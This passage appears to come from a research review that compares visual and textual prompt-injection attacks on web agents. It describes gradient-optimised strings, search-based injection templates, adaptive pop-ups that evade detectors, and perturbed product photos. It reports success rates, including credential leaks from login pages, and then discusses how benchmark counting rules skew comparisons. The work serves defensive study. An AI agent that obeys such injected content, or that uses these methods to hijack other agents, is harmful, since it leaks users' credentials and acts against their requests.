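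Automatic filters do poorly against both pixel perturbations and readable pop-ups once the attacker adapts. The detector SnapGuard flagged perturbed photos inside screenshots no more often than harmless pages. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, tested the same detector on pop-ups that look like ordinary sign-in, security or permission notices but have buttons leading to a harmful page or download. With fixed pop-ups, the attacker reached the final goal, such as getting the agent to type into a fake sign-in page, in 24.3% of runs on a screenshot-only agent protected by SnapGuard. After a language model had rewritten the pop-ups for up to ten rounds using the detector's feedback, the rate was 78.3%. Being hard to detect is therefore a reason to count pixel perturbations, but not to treat them as a special category.

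### Text attacks with as much search behind them

The closest textual equivalent of a pixel perturbation is a string optimised with the victim model's gradients. Wu and colleagues didn't try one, because no open component of their agents took text as input. In *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack*, Johnson, Pham and Le (2025) optimised such a string against a Llama-3.1-8B agent that reads the accessibility tree.

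Their objective is

minimise over s: −Σᵢ log p(y | preᵢ, s, postᵢ).

Here s is the attacker's string, y is the action the attacker wants, and preᵢ and postᵢ are the parts of the agent's prompt before and after s for the i-th user request. The objective is the same as the white-box image objective, except that s replaces δ and no budget limits how odd s may look.

Johnson and colleagues search over tokens with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method from jailbreak research. In each round, the program uses the gradient to shortlist promising replacement tokens, tries a batch of replacements on the model, and keeps the best. With a batch of 128, a search took less than three hours on average.

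For each of five real websites, they optimised one string on 25 requests and tested it on 200. The target actions included clicking a banner advertisement and closing the browser tab. The attack success rate was at least 83% on every site. They also optimised a string on eight login pages to make the agent send the user's credentials elsewhere. On six of eleven other login pages (55%), the agent leaked the username or the password, and on three it leaked both.

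These results follow much the same pattern as those of white-box pixel attacks. Success is high on familiar pages and lower on unfamiliar ones, and the strings failed completely on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Johnson and colleagues expect that optimising on several models at once would help, as it did in earlier work on jailbreaks.

Johnson and colleagues' 83% isn't directly comparable with WebMirage's 85% to 96%. They tested one small model on pages that didn't change, so the attack could target a click on a fixed element number. But some of their requests were harder for the attacker. The strings tended to fail when the user asked for something with only one obvious action, such as following the company on Twitter. WebMirage's tests had no such requests, because several items on the page always satisfied the user.

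An attacker can also search without gradients. *AgentVigil* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a collection of known injection templates. A small language model shortens, expands, rephrases or combines them, and the program tries each new version on the agent. The only feedback is whether the attack worked. The program favours versions that succeed often or that succeed on a task where every earlier version failed.

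Wang and colleagues ran this search against GPT-4o on 99 of Wu and colleagues' adversarial tasks, with the attacker controlling a piece of text. Handwritten injections succeeded on 36% of these tasks and the search reached 70%. They then took the five best prompts and tried them on 100 tasks that the search hadn't used:

| Agent's model | Handwritten text | Prompts found by search on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
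| GPT-4o | 44% | 59% |
| GPT-4o mini | 29% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (experimental) | 50% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51% | 42% |

The prompts were in ordinary English, which every language model can process, and they transferred to a Google model without further work. Optimised strings and cross-architecture pixel perturbations rarely do this. Claude was the exception to the prompts' transfer, and Wang and colleagues suspect that it is more vulnerable to simple injections than to elaborate ones.

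Part of the gain may come from the number of tries. In a companion experiment on office-assistant tasks, Wang and colleagues counted a task as hijacked if any of their five prompts worked. If they did the same here, the attacker had several attempts at each task, whereas a seller's photo gets one. The gain also disappeared when the agent had simple defences. On the search tasks, the five prompts succeeded in 60% of cases without a defence but only 27% to 33% with one, about the same as handwritten text. The search for prompts hadn't taken the defences into account.

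Another kind of search, used in *MUZZLE* by Syros, Rose and colleagues, also chooses where to put the text. It records how the agent carries out an ordinary task, picks the page elements the agent pays attention to, writes an injection for one of them and revises it after each failure. The paper reports successes out of five runs for each attacker goal. Adding up the eleven rows for GPT-4o gives 55 runs, in which the agent adopted the attacker's goal 43 times (78%) and completed it 18 times (33%).

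The AdaptiveVPI benchmark, in which Zhang and colleagues rewrote their pop-ups, comes closest to an equal attack effort on each observation mode. They ran the same ten-round search against a screenshot-only agent and one that also receives a numbered list of page elements, both using the open model Qwen3-VL-8B. Averaged over the defences they tested, the attack reached its final goal in 91.87% of runs on the screenshot-only agent and 91.99% on the other.

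This is weak evidence that observation mode makes no difference. Neither agent was text-only, and the pop-up's wording reached both only through the screenshot. The unrevised pop-ups had already succeeded in 92.0% and 89.3% of runs without defences, which left little room for a difference. The averages are also close partly because large differences in opposite directions cancel out. Under DeAction, a guard that checks each action against the user's request, the rates were 88.3% for the screenshot-only agent and 74.1% for the other agent. When the prompt contained worked examples of resisting such attacks, the rates were 69.8% and 95.2%.

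### Four agents under four counting rules

Wu and colleagues' figures for GPT-4o show how much a ranking can depend on which attacks are counted. Text injection succeeded in 40% of cases, the captioner attack in 31%, and the CLIP attack in 19% when GPT-4o wrote its own captions and 10% when it had none. AgentVigil's two success rates for handwritten attacks, 36% and 44%, also average 40%, so the text figure seems reproducible.

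The example below assumes that the 40% applies to all three versions of the agent. It adds a hypothetical text-only agent that also runs on GPT-4o, with an ASR of 50% under text injection, on the theory that it has no screenshot to contradict a false claim. Each rule counts a different set of attacks:

| Agent | Text only | White-box images | Transfer only | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With open captioner | 40% | 31% | Not measured | 40–71% |
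| Writes its own captions | 40% | No open component | 19% | 40–59% |
| Screenshot, no captions | 40% | No open component | 10% | 40–50% |
| Text-only (hypothetical) | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

If only text attacks count, the text-only agent is the most vulnerable and the others tie. If only white-box image attacks count, only the agent with the open captioner is vulnerable. Under the transfer rule, the agent that writes its own captions is the most vulnerable of those tested, and the text-only agent is the least.

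In the worst case, the attacker uses whichever channel works on each task. The ASR then ranges from the higher of the two separate rates, if the image attack works only on tasks where the text attack also works, to their sum, if the two never work on the same task. For the agent with an open captioner, the range is 40% to 71%. If successes in the two channels were statistically independent, its ASR would be 1 − 0.60 × 0.69, or about 59%. The same calculation gives 51% for the agent that writes its own captions and 46% for the one without captions, so the text-only agent would come third.

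The published averages aren't enough to settle this ranking because they don't show which tasks each attack succeeded on. Researchers who have run both attacks on the same tasks could settle it by counting the tasks where at least one succeeded.

The ranking also depends on the invented 50%. At 40%, the text-only agent would be the safest or tied for safest in the worst case. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) reports one of the few direct comparisons, using Gemini 2.5 Flash on calendar tasks. Injected text succeeded in 9 of 104 runs (8.7%) when the agent received only the accessibility tree and 11 of 105 (10.5%) when it also received a screenshot. The difference isn't significant, but its standard error is about four points, so either mode could be several points more vulnerable.

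For closed models of that period, search effort matters more than either assumption. If the 59% that AgentVigil reached on held-out tasks replaced the 40%, the worst case for the agent without captions would rise from 40–50% to 59–69%. This 19-point increase from a stronger text attack is almost twice what the CLIP pixel attack can add to that agent.

### What existing benchmarks count

Several benchmarks leave out pixel perturbations, so they are more likely to understate the exposure of screenshot agents than to exaggerate it. Zhang and colleagues explicitly exclude pixel changes from the scope of AdaptiveVPI. By their account, WASP plants human-written instructions in user content such as forum comments, VPI-Bench states the malicious task openly in pop-ups, emails and chat messages, and RedTeamCUA plants instructions in editable content for agents that use both a browser and an operating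 system. Han and colleagues list SecureWebArena among the benchmarks for instruction-based attacks. None of these descriptions mentions images optimised with gradients.

Wu and colleagues include both channels in their benchmark and report them separately. WAInjectBench, a test of detectors, also includes imperceptible perturbations, and according to Zhang and colleagues the detectors largely miss them. Du and colleagues, who built SnapGuard, define prompt injection broadly enough to cover both pixel changes and visible instructions. Attack success rates for "prompt injection" from two studies can therefore cover different sets of attacks.

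Comparisons of observation modes are rarer still. VPI-Bench tests some agents that see only screenshots and others that also receive page elements, but none that are text-only, and AdaptiveVPI copies this design. The calendar comparison uses the accessibility tree alone by default in its main experiments, partly because this guarantees that the injected text reaches the agent exactly as written. This is a sensible way to measure how a model handles text, but it excludes every attack that depends on rendering.

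Prompt-injection rates from two companies' system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks, are comparable only if both companies say whether the agent received images, whether the attacker could alter them, and how many attempts the attacker had. A low attack success rate in a text-only test would not show how well the model's image encoder resists a white-box perturbation.

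### How the choice of cases changes the ASR

Wu and colleagues start each agent at the trigger, which separates the agent's weakness from its chance of meeting an attack. That chance matters to users, and it can vary with the channel. In Syros and colleagues' forum tests, attacks in new posts mostly failed because other posts soon buried them and the agent never read them, while attacks in replies to existing posts worked much better.

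Observation mode can also affect whether an agent encounters the attack. Depending on the agent's settings, its accessibility tree may list items further down the page than the screenshot shows, so a text-only agent could read an attacker's listing that a screenshot agent never scrolls to. Starting both agents at the trigger would remove this difference.

Researchers also often keep only the tasks that an agent completes without an attack. Suppose an agent can complete 60 of 100 tasks, and the attacker succeeds on half of those and a tenth of the rest. The ASR is 50% on the tasks it can complete and 34% on all tasks. The second figure is lower partly because a weak agent often fails at the attacker's goal too. Across models, Wu and colleagues found higher ASRs on agents that completed more of the users' tasks.

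Their own tasks all require looking at the page, so a text-only agent would fail many of them even with no attacker present. It would then look safe only because it couldn't do the tasks.

Han and colleagues' filter also drops every case in which the agent would have chosen the attacker's item anyway. In 100 runs on a page with four equally suitable lamps, for example, an agent might pick the attacker's lamp 25 times without an attack. If a weak perturbation switches 15 of the other 75 runs to that lamp, the ASR is 40% counting all selections and 20% counting only changed decisions. If a strong perturbation switches 70 of the 75, the figures are 95% and 93%. The filter matters most for weak attacks, which include the transfer attacks that a fair comparison has to measure.

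Testing each agent only on the tasks it completes without an attack creates a further problem when the agents see different things. A screenshot agent might complete 60 of 100 tasks and a text-only agent 30, mostly those where the text alone is enough. If attackers hijack 24 of the screenshot agent's completed tasks and 12 of the text-only agent's, both attack success rates are 40%. The text-only agent was hijacked on half as many tasks, but it also completed half as many. Comparing the agents only on tasks that both complete removes the difference in difficulty, but it also removes the tasks for which people want a screenshot agent.

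The calendar comparison shows that such ratios can be unstable. With only the accessibility tree, the agent completed 13 user tasks and fell for 9 injections. With a screenshot added, it completed 9 and fell for 11. That is 0.7 hijackings per completed task without the screenshot and 1.2 with it, a much larger relative gap than 8.7% against 10.5%. Both gaps come from the same small counts, and neither is reliable.

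Newer models complete more tasks, and the effect of observation mode varies between them. *ProjGuard* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 completed 61.5% of computer-use tasks from screenshots alone, 68.0% with an accessibility tree added, and 56.4% from labelled screenshots. GPT-5.2 completed 59.0%, 59.0% and 56.4% in the same three conditions. The test had no text-only condition, so it can't show how an agent would perform without images.

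Studies also differ in which event they count as success. Zhang and colleagues record whether the agent reaches the attacker's page, whether it does anything there, and whether it completes the harmful action. When SnapGuard protected the screenshot-only agent against the unrevised pop-ups, 76.7% of the runs with an attacker's page reached it, but none interacted with it, because the detector raised an alarm first. The attack still achieved its final goal in 24.3% of all runs, entirely through pop-ups that started a download with one click. The defence therefore looks weak if success means reaching the page, but perfect if it means interacting with it.

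### What a fair comparison would report

A fair comparison has to give both channels the same attacker. A seller who alters one photo can usually also write a title and description, so the natural rival to a perturbed photo is optimised text in those fields. Hidden text in the page code needs more control, and its rival is a perturbation of the whole page. Pairing the attacks this way gives four comparisons:

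| Attacker | Text attack | Image attack |
|---|---|---|
| Seller with the victim's weights | Gradient-optimised string in the listing | White-box perturbation of the product photo |
| Seller without the weights | Wording found by repeated trials | Perturbation computed on several surrogate models |
| Page owner with the victim's weights | Gradient-optimised string hidden in the page code | White-box perturbation of the whole page |
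| Page owner without the weights | Hidden wording found by repeated trials | Whole-page perturbation computed on surrogate models |

Researchers have tested most of these attacks separately, but no published study appears to have run both attacks in a row with equal effort on the same tasks. Wu and colleagues came close for a seller without access to the model's weights, but they optimised the images and wrote the text by hand, choosing wording that worked on GPT-4V.

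Equal effort is hard to define, because a gradient step and a trial on the live agent are different things. Researchers could still report the computing time and victim queries each attack uses, and plot the ASR against both. If the curve for one channel is still rising at the end of the budget, its final value is a lower bound and can't be used to rank the channels. A single handwritten template is the first point on such a curve. The attacks also need the same number of tries per task, and the attackers need equal knowledge of any defence.

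Each agent's row should include its attack success rate (ASR) in each channel, its ASR when the attacker may use either channel, and its clean-task success. The table should include structural zeros, with a label explaining them, so that readers can count them when measuring exposure and exclude them when measuring a model's resistance. The report should also give the number of tasks before and after each filter, because readers need those counts to convert an ASR on selected tasks into hijackings per 100 requests.

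For an agent on a closed model, outsiders can fill in only the rows for attacks that don't need the model's weights. The white-box rows would stay blank unless the model's developer ran those attacks. A blank cell is better than 0% because readers could take 0% to mean that the agent is immune, like an agent that receives no images.
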